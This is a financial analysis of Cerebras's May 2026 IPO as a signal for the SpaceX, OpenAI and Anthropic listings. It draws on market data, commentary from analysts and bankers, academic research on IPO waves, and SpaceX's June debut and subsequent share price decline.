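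The Dow is a poor measure of enthusiasm for AI. According to S&P Global, at the end of January it gave more weight to banks and industrial companies than the S&P 500 did, and less to technology. By 14 May the Dow had risen 4.2% since the start of the year, while the Nasdaq composite had risen 14.6%.

### How much the market explains

Cerebras's shares rose 68% that day, much more than the market's gain can explain. Even if they moved five times as much as the Nasdaq composite, which rose 0.9%, the market would account for less than 5 of those 68 percentage points.

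Other AI companies are a closer comparison. Semiconductor shares rose only 0.5%, as some investors took profits after a rally the day before. Cisco's results may have mattered more. Investors first traded on them on Thursday, after Cerebras had set its price, and strong orders for data center equipment were good news for a company that sells AI computers. If the news justified the same percentage rise for Cerebras as for Cisco, it would explain about $25 of the $126 rise. The remaining $101 a share would be due to the low offer price, the small float and demand from investors who had missed out the night before.

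The indexes also moved little while Cerebras was raising its price, a period when the market could have had a larger effect. Closing levels from AP (2026) and Briefing.com's *Dow Slips From Early Gains as Salesforce, McDonald’s Weigh* (2026) show that the S&P 500 rose 1.5% and the Nasdaq composite 2.3% between the closes on 7 May and 13 May. In that time Cerebras went from a range of $115 to $125 to an offer price of $185, which was 54% above the middle of the range. Nvidia gained more than the indexes, roughly 5% between 8 May and 13 May, but this was still far less than the increase in Cerebras's price.

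The recovery since March was much larger, but most of it came before the roadshow, so Cerebras and its banks already knew about it when they chose the first range. It could still have contributed if they were slow to adjust. Bankers who remembered companies postponing their listings in the spring had reason to start low, and they may have learned how far investors' confidence had recovered only when the orders came in. The published figures are not enough to separate this effect from demand for Cerebras in particular.

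The recovery was also narrow. Stocktwits' *CSCO, NVDA, AMZN, CAT, AAPL, UNH* found that six companies, most of them benefiting from AI spending, had driven the Dow back to 50,000, while most other Dow stocks had fallen since February. Some analysts worried about speculation in AI shares, according to Briefing.com, but investors had bought chip and large technology shares whenever prices dipped.

Money flowing into companies that supply AI data centers therefore helped drive both the record indexes and the Cerebras debut. SpaceX planned to list only a month later and could hope that this demand would last. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to wait longer, and as buyers of computing power they had to fund the spending that made Cisco, Nvidia and Cerebras attractive.

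## How the debut was read in May and early June 2026

Analysts were calling Cerebras's debut a test ten days before its shares began trading. On 4 May, the day the roadshow began, Wang, Saini and Biswas of Reuters quoted Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, which compiles indexes of newly listed companies. Muehlbauer called the offering "an important signal deal" that would show whether public investors were ready to fund fast-growing AI infrastructure companies.

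Shortly before the pricing, Martin Peers of the technology news site The Information asked a narrower question in *Cerebras IPO Will Test Investor Appetite for AI Chip Startups*, which was how many AI chip designers the public market could support. On 14 May, after the pricing but before the first trade, Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital said good trading would reinforce the idea that investors wanted promising AI companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras indicated to open about 90% higher in U.S. market debut* (2026).

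So they saw the debut as a test of three different things: AI infrastructure, chip designers and AI companies in general. Only Kennedy's test clearly covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What analysts and investors said after trading began

After the shares opened at $350, Nicholas Smith, also of Renaissance Capital, told Reuters (*Cerebras shares skyrocket in debut as AI mania grips markets*, 2026) that the offer price had looked reasonable at 5.8 times expected 2028 sales, but that the new price was high even by that measure. His multiple implies 2028 sales of roughly $8 billion to $10 billion, so even his case for the offer price depended on Cerebras's sales growing at least fifteenfold in three years.

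The next day, Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) suggested that the debut might help start a wave of listings, including by smaller AI-related companies that had been content to stay private. But it warned that if the shares fell a long way, small investors might hesitate to buy into the next big AI offering. Its example was the design software company Figma, which had a spectacular debut in 2025 and had since lost more than 80% of its first-day value. Garfinkle's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026) made the same comparison and said that the first-day numbers "aren't the real test".

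The venture capital firm Benchmark's $268 million investment in Cerebras was worth $5.5 billion at the close. Yet Eric Vishria, a partner at the firm, compared an IPO to the day when professional sports teams pick college players, and said a good day did not necessarily lead to a good career, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*.

Rick Heitzmann of the venture firm FirstMark expected the debut to encourage other companies to go public: "Hey, jump in, the water's warm." Sam Lessin of Slow Ventures found it hard to care about anything except the three giant listings still to come. The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* took both remarks from CNBC. Venture firms make much of their money by selling their stakes after an IPO, so they benefit when others believe the market will welcome new listings.

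On 17 May, Renaissance Capital's chief executive, Bill Smith, speculated in the firm's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026) that SpaceX was "no doubt thrilled" by Cerebras's trading. He also noted that Cerebras's shares had fallen 10% on their second day. Three of the analysts quoted here worked for Renaissance Capital, so their views are not independent of one another. The firm sells IPO research and runs funds that invest in new listings.

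Most of the investors who commented were not from the large funds that SpaceX had to persuade, and those funds had little reason to say in advance how much they would pay.

### Bankers and lawyers

Bankers were the most optimistic. About a week after the debut, several spoke to the Financial Times for *Wall Street prepares for boom in tech IPOs after Cerebras’ success*. Jamie Turturici of Barclays, who had worked on the Cerebras listing, said his team had its largest group of IPO candidates in more than six years, with chip companies "racing to get to market". Magdalena Heinrich of Bank of America, one of the five lead banks on the SpaceX offering, said the US market was on pace for nearly $90 billion of IPOs that year.

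Rob Stowe, also of Barclays, said that investors' engagement recalled bumper years such as 2021. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because New York listings fell from 1,010 in 2021, including shell companies set up to buy private businesses, to 148 two years later, according to the same article.

On 27 May, Arnaud Blanchard of Morgan Stanley wrote that the IPO market was "much broader than just one or two themes". Morgan Stanley was a lead bank for both Cerebras and SpaceX. All four bankers worked for firms that earn fees when companies list.

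Few capital-markets lawyers have commented publicly by name. Law360's *Cerebras' Mega IPO Boosts Confidence In AI Pipeline* reported in mid-May that deals attorneys had received the debut well. The announcements from Cerebras's counsel, Latham & Watkins, and the underwriters' counsel, Davis Polk (*Cerebras Systems $6.4 billion IPO*), mainly describe the offering and credit the lawyers involved.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Drive Work to Big Law Practices* (2026) carried the fullest statements on 5 June, three weeks after the debut. Ian Schuman of Latham, which had advised Cerebras, called the market "definitely open" and was fairly confident that companies would bring their listings forward. But he expected listings to speed up if the larger deals did well, which made SpaceX's listing more important than Cerebras's.

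Ryan Dzierniejko of Skadden was more guarded, saying that large offerings can encourage others but can also make the market more cautious if they price or trade poorly. His colleague Thomas Ivey said the firm was working with many large clients preparing to go public. Both lawyers also gain from a busy market, although Dzierniejko's warning did not promote one.

Gibson Dunn was advising SpaceX, Cooley and Wachtell were advising OpenAI, and Wilson Sonsini was advising Anthropic. The gun-jumping rules gave lawyers at those firms good reason to keep quiet.

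### The case for Cerebras as a gauge

Investors paid $5.55 billion for Cerebras shares, at a price above a range the company had already raised. The offer price was also more than double the $89 a share that private investors had paid a few months earlier. This was encouraging for SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations also came from private deals, because it showed that the public would pay more than private backers had for at least one highly valued AI company.

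Demand was not limited to Cerebras, either. Renaissance Capital listed 14 IPOs for that week, including these:

| Company | Business | Raised | Offer price against middle of range | Change from offer price by 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | AI chips | $5.55 billion | +54% | +51% |
| Fervo Energy | Geothermal power | $1.89 billion | +20% | +52% |
| Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust | Data centers | $1.75 billion | 0% | +1% |
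| GMR Solutions | Emergency medical services | $479 million | −36% | −11% |
| EagleRock Land | Land in an oil region | $320 million | 0% | +16% |
| VIDA Global | AI agents | $15 million | −16% | −37% |

Fervo, which hopes to supply the constant power that data centers need, did about as well as Cerebras. The Blackstone trust's flat price is not a bad sign, since the trust was newly formed and its market value equaled the money it had just raised. VIDA's fall shows that an AI label wasn't enough to hold up a stock, although a $15 million offering is weak evidence of how large funds behave. EagleRock gives Blanchard's claim of a broad market some support, but GMR had to cut its offering price sharply and its shares still fell.

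The debut also gave banks a new public price to cite. Bankers often value a company by comparing it with similar listed ones, and the closest earlier example was CoreWeave. Cerebras's offering valued it at 78 times its 2025 sales. Anthropic was discussing a private valuation of about $900 billion, and The Next Web put its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $30 billion in early April. The valuation was about 30 times that figure, but about 100 times Anthropic's annualized revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025. Depending on which revenue figure they used, a bank could cite Cerebras to argue that Anthropic was cheap, or a skeptical fund could cite it to argue that Anthropic was expensive.

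### Chips, models and rockets

Cerebras sells chips and computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models, and investors could want one without the other. Even within computing, one company's success may not carry over to another. Parekh, quoting Peers's article in the newsletter *AI* before the pricing, included the point that a shortage of computing capacity was a reason to buy CoreWeave but not necessarily Cerebras.

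Heinrich told the Financial Times that chips and power were the two most direct ways to invest in the AI build-out on public markets. Some people who bought Cerebras may therefore have preferred OpenAI or Anthropic but couldn't buy their shares. Those investors would be ready to buy the AI developers' shares when they listed, though they might also sell Cerebras to pay for them. The first-day price doesn't show how many such investors there were. It is an even weaker guide to SpaceX's listing, because SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite services as well as AI.

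### Thirteen times the money

SpaceX wanted to raise about $75 billion, more than 13 times the $5.55 billion Cerebras had raised before the over-allotment option. All US IPOs in 2026 through mid-May had raised $28 billion, according to Renaissance Capital. The Next Web expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to seek more than $150 billion between them, and questioned whether the market had enough money for all three. Investors can buy an offering the size of Cerebras's without selling much else, but they might have to sell other shares to buy $75 billion of SpaceX.

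Those who consider Cerebras's debut a useful test for the larger listings can point to the $64 billion to $70 billion of shares that investors had ordered at the launch price, almost as much as SpaceX wanted to raise. SpaceX could also expect help from index funds. Nasdaq had introduced rules that let very large new listings join the Nasdaq-100 quickly, and funds that track the index then have to buy them.

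Neither reply is very strong, because many of the orders were probably inflated and index funds would buy SpaceX in the market after the IPO, not at the offer price. The size gap seems the most serious objection, because a successful small offering doesn't test whether investors can fund a huge one.

### Inflated orders and a small float

Inflated orders also weaken the claim that demand was 20 times supply. The $10 billion of interest that investors had indicated earlier may be more reliable. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Target Up to $4 Billion* (2026) reported that figure on 1 May, before formal marketing began, when funds had less reason to exaggerate. The completed sale at $185 a share is stronger evidence of demand than either figure.

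The first-day rise to $311 is a less reliable guide, because at most 17% of the shares could trade. Scarcity may lift SpaceX's price less, since its effect depends on how much money investors want to put in compared with the value of the shares on sale. SpaceX planned to sell an even smaller share of itself, about 4%, but that stock would be worth $75 billion, more than six times the value of the Cerebras float at the first day's close.

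The second day of trading could have shown how much the scarcity of shares mattered, but sources conflict on how many more became available. Axios reported about 30 million that morning, which would have nearly doubled the float. The prospectus terms for employees allowed only up to 2.5 million. If Axios was right, the day's 10% fall was fairly mild for that much new supply. If the smaller figure is right, the float grew by about 7%, and the fall is weak evidence of what would happen once insiders could sell freely.

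### A signal that depends partly on OpenAI

Buying Cerebras stock was partly a bet on OpenAI, which had lent Cerebras money, held warrants for its shares and was expected to become its largest customer. Nolan and Goldman noted that Cerebras had not yet recognized revenue from the OpenAI contract. Karl Alomar of the venture firm M13, which had not invested in Cerebras, told Garfinkle that investors wanted to see customers other than OpenAI.

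This arguably makes Cerebras a better gauge of OpenAI. Investors in Cerebras presumably expected OpenAI to raise enough money, perhaps through an IPO, to pay for years of computing. But they could expect that without wanting to buy OpenAI's shares.

For Anthropic, Cerebras's tie to OpenAI could even have the opposite effect. If Anthropic took many of OpenAI's customers, it would become more valuable, but Cerebras's main contract would look less safe. A rise in Cerebras shares could therefore partly reflect confidence in OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

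### Four different predictions

Commentators who said the debut was good news for the larger listings were often predicting different things: that the deals would go ahead, come sooner or price higher, or that the shares would trade well afterwards. These outcomes don't necessarily occur together.

| Prediction | Who suggested it | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large deals go ahead | Heitzmann, Axios | The three companies complete their IPOs roughly when planned | A company postpones because demand is weak |
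| They come sooner | Schuman | A listing before late June for SpaceX, October for Anthropic or the fourth quarter for OpenAI | Listings on or after those dates |
| They price higher | Augment Pulse | A valuation above $1.75 trillion for SpaceX, $900 billion for Anthropic or $852 billion for OpenAI | Valuations at or below those levels |
| They trade well | Turturici, by implication | Shares stay above the offer price for months, including after lock-ups end | Shares fall below the offer price |

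The first prediction is a weak test of Cerebras as a gauge. Bankers told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic needed more capital than private markets could provide, so both had a strong reason to list regardless of how Cerebras performed. A delay might not show that the gauge was wrong either, because a company that isn't ready to be public can postpone even when investors are eager. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already cautioned that the company was not ready, according to The Next Web.

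Augment Pulse's newsletter *The Big Story* predicted higher offer prices, arguing that after big first-day jumps at the software company Snowflake and the rental site Airbnb, the next companies to list had priced their shares more aggressively. An owner who sees Cerebras leave $3.78 billion on the table will push the banks for a higher offer price. But a higher price leaves buyers less room for profit, so the shares are less likely to trade well.

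To support the hope of good trading, Turturici said IPO shares had beaten the wider market that year. Their lead was small in Renaissance Capital's IPO index, which covers recent listings from more than one year. The index had gained 10.8% in 2026 by 14 May, compared with 10.0% for the S&P 500.

An article on the trading site MetaTrader in late May predicted the opposite, warning buyers of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic about a "pop and drop" cycle. It cited Cerebras, Figma and the cryptocurrency company Bullish, whose shares had jumped from $37 to more than $115 on their first day and later fell about 70%. These examples show that a strong first day doesn't prevent a later fall, but they were chosen because they fell, so they can't show how often that happens after a big debut.

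Axios's warning about small investors is a separate, conditional prediction. It would be supported if Cerebras's shares fell sharply and the public then avoided the next AI offering. It would be weakened if a large AI company listed successfully while Cerebras was trading below its offer price.

### Did anyone change a plan because of Cerebras?

SpaceX is the best candidate. On 15 May, the day after the debut, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX accelerates IPO timeline, targets June 12 listing on Nasdaq, sources say* (2026) reported that the company had brought its planned listing forward from late June. SpaceX hoped to publish its prospectus on 20 May, start its roadshow on 4 June and begin trading on 12 June.

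The change in SpaceX's schedule may not have been a response to Cerebras's debut, despite the timing. Reuters' sources attributed it partly to the SEC reviewing SpaceX's documents faster than expected, and the article did not mention Cerebras. If SpaceX had waited to see Cerebras's first day of trading, it would also have had to rearrange a schedule involving 21 banks within a day.

Cerebras could still have had some influence. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup were lead banks on both offerings and knew about the strong orders before the debut. The sources said the SEC's speed was only part of the explanation, so there may have been other causes, but no one involved has said on the record that Cerebras was one of them.

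SpaceX's other plans hardly changed. After the debut, Reuters reported the same fundraising and valuation targets as reports in April had. By 5 June, Bloomberg put the valuation at nearly $1.8 trillion instead of $1.75 trillion, though the difference could be just rounding. News outlets had also reported Anthropic's valuation of about $900 billion before Cerebras listed.

Turturici's remark that chip companies were "racing to get to market" is closer to evidence that Cerebras's debut affected other listings, but Turturici did not name the companies or say that Cerebras had changed their dates. SpaceX's planned listing may also have influenced when Cerebras and others went public. Muehlbauer said on 4 May that companies were rushing to list before SpaceX absorbed investors' attention and money, and Nicholas Smith gave Morningstar a similar explanation for Cerebras's timing.

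By 11 June, attention had moved on. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, wrote that SpaceX's trading would set the benchmark for OpenAI and Anthropic.

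## What research says about one listing predicting the next

People who called Cerebras a test assumed that companies and investors can learn from one IPO about the next. Finance researchers have studied that idea for decades, because IPOs come in waves that often follow high first-day returns.

### Who pays for the information

A company's value depends partly on factors it shares with similar companies, such as future demand for AI computing, and partly on factors specific to it, such as how well its chips work. The shared factors are hardest to judge when the first company in a group goes public. Its bankers ask funds what they would pay, and the funds spend time and money working that out. Once the offer price is public, similar companies can use that information for free, so each has a reason to let another go first.

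*Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services* (Benveniste, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2001) tested a theory of how banks get around this. Banks reward funds for their research with a low offer price. Few companies would volunteer to go first if they had to bear the whole cost, so banks spread it by leaving the funds some profit on later offerings too. This practice, called bundling, works only if the same few banks handle most of the deals.

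On this theory, part of the $3.78 billion that Cerebras gave up by selling its shares below their market price paid for information that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could also use. Morgan Stanley, a lead bank for both Cerebras and SpaceX, was well placed to spread that cost across the two listings.

### Why banks raise the price too little

A fund that thinks a share is worth $30 has a reason to keep quiet if the bank thinks it is worth $20. According to a theory that Benveniste and Spindt published in 1989, banks get honest answers by raising the offer price less than the good news justifies, which is called partial adjustment. If the bank settles on $25, the company gets $5 more per share and the fund still makes $5. In 1993 Hanley found this pattern in real offerings. The further the offer price rose above the expected price, the more the shares gained on their first day.

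Lowry and Schwert (2000) summarize both papers in *IPO Market Cycles* and measure the effect in 3,832 US IPOs from 1985 to 1997. They compared each offer price with the middle of the first price range and controlled for factors such as the company's size and the bank's reputation. An offer price 10% above the middle was associated with a first-day return 8.94 percentage points higher. An offer price 10% below the middle was associated with a return only 2.07 points lower, so banks adjusted offer prices much more fully for bad news than for good news.

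Cerebras's offer price of $185 was 54.2% above the $120 midpoint of its first range:

54.2 × 0.894 = 48 percentage points of extra first-day return

That comes on top of what a similar company would have gained if it had priced at the midpoint. Ritter gives average first-day returns by where the offer price fell relative to the original range, which suggest a baseline:

| Offer price | All years, 1980–2025 | 2020–2025 | 2001–2019 | 1999–2000 |
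|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the range | 50% | 51% | 38% | 122% |
| Within the range | 12% | 21% | 12% | 26% |
| Below the range | 3% | 6% | 3% | 8% |

Adding 48 points to the long-run average of 12% for offerings priced within their range gives 60%. Using the recent average of 21% gives 69%, close to Cerebras's actual rise of 68%.

The match is partly luck, because the sum combines two different samples, the model's typical error was about 19 points, and few companies raise their price by close to 54%. But on Wednesday evening, someone who knew only the first range and the offer price could have predicted a very large jump. The jump was therefore mostly a delayed effect of the demand that had already pushed the price up to $185, and counting it as a second, independent sign of demand is a mistake.

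Payment for information may not be the whole explanation, and bankers may simply be cautious. Lowry and Schwert cite research by Loughran and Ritter showing that offer prices also adjust only partly to rises in the stock market, which banks can see without paying anyone.

### Do high first-day returns bring more listings?

Lowry and Schwert also looked at monthly figures for the whole US market from 1960 to 1997 and found that more companies went public after months with high first-day returns. For 1985 to 1997, their estimates imply that an average first-day return 10 percentage points higher led to about 4.5 more IPOs the next month, when the usual number was 32. For the full period, the estimated increase is less than one IPO.

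The increase came from more companies filing and perhaps from fewer withdrawing. Companies didn't get through registration any faster. By one measure, registrations took longer after high returns, which weighs against the expectation that Cerebras would bring the larger listings forward.

Lowry and Schwert then split first-day returns into the return expected for that type of company, the return from information that banks had learned during registration but not fully reflected in the offer price, and the surprise when trading began. Only the second part reliably predicted more IPOs. The surprise had no detectable effect on new filings, and its link with completed offerings was not statistically reliable. In the published version (2002), they also conclude that information from the registration period mainly drives the pattern.

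Companies thinking of going public could learn from Cerebras that funds had agreed to pay $185 for shares first offered at around $120, but the close at $311 added little useful information.

The study can't show that one company's success causes others to list. *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* describes a competing theory by Pástor and Veronesi, in which owners wait for good market conditions and many then go public at once. A strong market in May could have produced both Cerebras's high price and SpaceX's decision to go ahead, even if SpaceX had ignored Cerebras.

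### Offerings made at the same time

Benveniste and colleagues come closer to testing whether companies respond to each other. They sorted 6,181 completed and 1,422 withdrawn US IPOs from 1985 to 2000 into 48 industries. For each company, they checked what happened to others in its industry between its filing and its pricing or withdrawal.

Companies raised more than planned when others in their industry did so, when those others had high first-day returns, and when the industry's shares beat the market. A typical rise (one standard deviation) in any one of these measures went with an increase of 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the company's own proceeds. The separate effect of first-day returns is slightly at odds with Lowry and Schwert's finding, though Benveniste and colleagues did not isolate the first-day surprise.

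Withdrawals also clustered within industries. While the average withdrawn offering was in registration, 44% of the other offerings already under way in its industry were canceled, compared with 9% for the average completed offering. Part of the gap exists because withdrawn offerings stayed in registration for an average of 285 days, compared with 75 for completed ones, so there was more time for other companies to cancel theirs.

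The first company in an industry to file in at least six months was 14.6% less likely to complete its IPO than companies that came late in a wave. If it did complete, its proceeds increased by 5.5 percentage points more than those of later companies. In the published version, Benveniste, Ljungqvist and colleagues (2003) also report that first-day returns were lower when more offerings of the same kind came at about the same time, as the bundling theory predicts.

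These results are hard to apply to the other three companies because the study matched companies by industry. A similar exercise would probably put Cerebras with electronics makers, SpaceX with aerospace companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic with software companies. Industry labels can be too narrow to capture an IPO's effects, though. Benveniste and colleagues suggest that the browser company Netscape's successful 1995 IPO also affected online retailers and server makers.

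News from the three months before a company filed had no effect on how it later changed its terms, presumably because the first terms already reflected that news. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had not published price ranges when Cerebras listed. If the debut influenced what SpaceX asked for, its first range would already include the effect, so comparing that range with the final offer price would not reveal it.

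### Why a high price is more informative than a low one

*IPO Market Timing* (Altı, 2005) offers a theory of why good results set off more listings than bad results prevent. In its model, some funds have private information about a whole group of companies. In equilibrium, a fund with good news sometimes bids high in the first offerings and sometimes stays out to save its advantage for later ones.

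Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and funds with good news act on it 60% of the time. The price is then high in 30% of cases, and the news is good in all of them. In the other 70%, the price is low, but there is still a 29% chance that the news was good and the funds hid it. A low price therefore doesn't rule out good news. CoreWeave's IPO fits this pattern, because it priced below its range before the shares more than quadrupled.

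The model predicts the strongest effect early in a hot market, which is roughly where Cerebras stood. But it also assumes that companies don't urgently need money. Those that do go public even after an earlier listing gets a low price. According to the bankers, OpenAI and Anthropic needed more capital than private investors could supply, so Cerebras's price should have mattered less to their decisions than to those of a smaller company that could wait.

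A more serious weakness is the assumption that no investor knowingly overpays. A fund that thinks Cerebras is worth $150 a share might pay $185 if it expects to sell at $300 the next morning. The high offer price would then partly reflect hopes for a first-day jump, making it weaker evidence of what investors thought the business was worth.

### What happened to earlier stocks that jumped

Even if a strong debut encourages other companies to list, their shares may not do well afterwards. University of Florida's *IPOs That Double At Debut Usually Dive In The Long Run* (1997) describes a study by Ritter of 21 IPOs that doubled on their first day, which found that they often lost money in the long run.

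One of the 21 was Yahoo, whose shares gained another 3,590% in the three years after their first day, according to Ritter's later figures. An investor who put the same amount into each of the 21 and held for three years would have made about 76% even if the other 20 stocks had become worthless. A group of big jumpers can therefore do well even if most of them disappoint.

The internet boom distorts the record further. The University of Florida's *Big IPO Runups of 1975-2025* (2025) lists 322 US IPOs that doubled on their first day, 194 of them in 1999 and 2000. The 856 companies that went public in those two years rose 65% on their first day on average, almost as much as Cerebras, and then lost 53% over three years, 32 percentage points worse than the market.

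Leaving out those two years gives a much better picture for technology companies. These are Ritter's average three-year returns for IPOs from 1980 to 2023:

| Technology IPOs, without 1999–2000 | Bought at offer price | Compared with market | Bought at first close | Compared with market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,689 | +73% | +26 points | +42% | −5 points |
| 963 with sales above $100 million | +83% | +43 points | +53% | +14 points |

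Cerebras, with sales of $510 million, belongs in the second row, where investors who bought at the first closing price beat the market on average. But the companies in that row rose only about 20% on their first day. Ritter counted just 630 first-day rises of more than 60% among about 8,190 IPOs from 1983 to 2023. Averages also depend on a few big winners. Investors who bought at the first close and held for three years lost money on 59% of the 8,883 IPOs from 1975 to 2020, and lost over half their investment on more than a third.

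More recent figures are mixed. IPOs of 2025 returned 13.9% on average that year, compared with 16% for the S&P 500, according to FX Leaders' *US IPOs Jump 13.9% in 2025, But Crypto and AI Stocks Lag*, which cites Bloomberg. Offerings above $1 billion gained 20%. In a June 2026 commentary, the investment firm Nationwide found that Renaissance Capital's fund of recent listings earned roughly half the return of the S&P 500 since 2013, with about twice the volatility.

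Ritter (1991), in *The Long-run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, studied companies that listed between 1975 and 1984 and found that those from the busiest years did worst. If Cerebras helped start a boom, investors in later offerings might earn poor returns.

### When a large sale absorbs the money

These studies all cover ordinary IPOs. SpaceX was seeking $75 billion, more than 1,100 times the $64 million raised by the average completed offering in Benveniste and colleagues' sample. By Ritter's count, which leaves out some types of offering, 90 US IPOs raised a total of $39 billion in 2025, and 311 raised $119 billion in the record year of 2021.

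At that size, the money an IPO takes out of the market could matter more than the information it provides. Braun and Larrain, in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, studied 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets. In the month of a large offering, existing shares that tended to move with the new one fell relative to other shares, and the effect lasted. Investors who wanted that kind of risk had more shares to choose from, so they valued each one less.

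The effect was stronger in markets less integrated with the rest of the world, so it should be weaker in the United States, where foreign investors can easily buy. But no US offering had come close to $75 billion, and the study measured the prices of existing shares, not how later IPOs did. Applying it to OpenAI and Anthropic requires a further inference that if a giant listing pushed down other AI shares, banks would have lower prices to compare the next company with, even if nobody thought worse of AI.

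Cerebras's offering was too small to cause much of this. SpaceX's IPO would give OpenAI and Anthropic a far better guide to demand for giant offerings, but it would also use up some of the money they hoped to raise.

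## SpaceX's June listing and OpenAI's postponement

SpaceX priced its shares at $135 on 11 June 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq the next day, about four weeks after Cerebras. It sold 555,555,555 shares for $75 billion, the largest IPO to that date. The over-allotment option covered another 83,333,333 shares, worth $11.25 billion. The underwriters appear to have used nearly all of it, because Deccan Chronicle's *Shares of SpaceX Fall Below Price of Wall Street Debut* (2026) put the total raised at more than $85 billion.

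At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion, which implies roughly 13.1 billion shares. The offering put about 4% of them in public hands, or just under 5% with the extra shares.

### Why a rocket company counted as an AI offering

SpaceX earned most of its money from Starlink, its satellite internet service. AI brought in $3.2 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or 17%. But SpaceX estimated in its prospectus that it could eventually compete for $28.5 trillion of annual spending, about nine-tenths of it in AI.

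Two contracts made SpaceX's AI business look much larger. On 6 May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the computing capacity of a SpaceX data center in Memphis. On 5 June, a week before the listing, Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity. Together the contracts were worth about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue, but the customers could cancel with 90 days' notice.

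SpaceX therefore depended on Anthropic somewhat as Cerebras depended on OpenAI. People who bought SpaceX shares as a bet on AI were partly betting that Anthropic would keep raising enough money to pay its bills.

### What the filings show about the date and the price

If SpaceX had fixed its listing date and price before 14 May, Cerebras's first day of trading could not have influenced either. The filings only partly establish whether SpaceX had done so.

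SpaceX split its shares five for one on 4 May, the day Cerebras started its roadshow, according to the amended prospectus SpaceX filed on 1 June. A split lowers the price of each share without changing what the company is worth, and companies often do one before selling shares to the public. SpaceX was clearly preparing its shares for sale before anyone knew how Cerebras would do.

Reuters made the exact dates public on 15 May, and SpaceX kept to all of them. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, so 4 June was the earliest day the SEC's 15-day rule allowed the roadshow to begin. The company was moving as fast as it could, but no filing shows when it chose those dates.

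SpaceX left the price and number of shares blank in its first public filing on 20 May, which Fortune (2026) noted is standard, and they were still blank on 1 June. It filed a second amendment on 3 June, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). The next day, SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave an expected price of $135.

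The filings don't show whether Cerebras affected the price. The valuation suggests that any effect was small, because $1.77 trillion is only 1% above the $1.75 trillion target reported in April. Some people expected more by then, and Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* gave a figure of more than $2 trillion when the prospectus came out.

### A fixed price and an ordinary first day

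SpaceX set a single price of $135 a share before its roadshow began, instead of publishing a price range, and kept it. Strong orders had pushed Cerebras's price up by 54% in nine days, but they could not raise SpaceX's fixed price.

Dina reported that by 11 June investors had ordered nearly four times the SpaceX shares on sale. Cerebras had drawn orders for 20 times the shares it offered, but SpaceX's orders were worth more than four times as much in dollars.

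| | Cerebras | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the over-allotment option | $5.55 billion | $75 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 14% | 4% |
| Value at the offer price, as a multiple of 2025 sales | 78 | 95 |
| Reported orders, as a multiple of shares on sale | more than 20 | nearly 4 |
| Reported orders in dollars | $64–70 billion | just under $300 billion |
| First-day return | 68% | 19% |
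| Money left on the table | $3.78 billion | $14.4 billion |

Funds had the same reasons to inflate their orders as before, so the $300 billion in orders does not measure what they wanted to spend. But even if they had asked for three times as much as they wanted, real demand would still have covered the largest IPO ever attempted. Cerebras's offering was too small to show whether demand on that scale existed.

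SpaceX's shares opened at $150 and closed near $161, 19% above the offer price. That rise was unremarkable, since offerings since 2020 that priced within their original range have returned an average of 21% on the first day, according to Ritter. But SpaceX's offering was so large that it still left almost four times as much money on the table as Cerebras's had.

Several analysts thought $135 was too much. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, estimated that the business was worth about $1.3 trillion, and Morningstar's analysts put it at $780 billion. The Morningstar analysts still expected the shares to rise at first, because few were available and index funds would soon have to buy some. They advised long-term investors to wait for a lower price.

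### From $225 to below the offer price

Those who waited got their chance within five weeks.

| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, opening | $150.00 | +11% |
| 12 June, close | about $161 | +19% |
| Mid-June, highest point | $225.64 | +67% |
| 18 June, during trading | $178.50 | +32% |
| 23 June, at the opening | $147.11 | +9% |
| 15 July, during trading | $134.00 | −1% |
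| 31 July, close | $108.37 | −20% |
| 4 August, close | $125.33 | −7% |
| 30 October, close | $134.72 | −0.2% |
| 27 November, quoted price | $127.44 | −6% |

The peak price comes from Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). SpaceX was briefly worth more than Microsoft or Amazon. Its 67% gain from the offer price almost equaled Cerebras's first-day return, but took a few days instead of a few hours.

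The rally faded quickly. In the Foreign Policy Journal, Scott (2026) described the fall on 18 June as a sign that euphoria was wearing off, which describes the fall more than it explains it. Combs (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* that five days later the price dipped below that of the first trade.

Buying by index funds did not keep SpaceX's share price up. The company joined the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, but by 15 July its shares had fallen about 13% since joining, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). Investors had known for weeks that index funds would buy the shares, so they could buy first and then sell to the funds.

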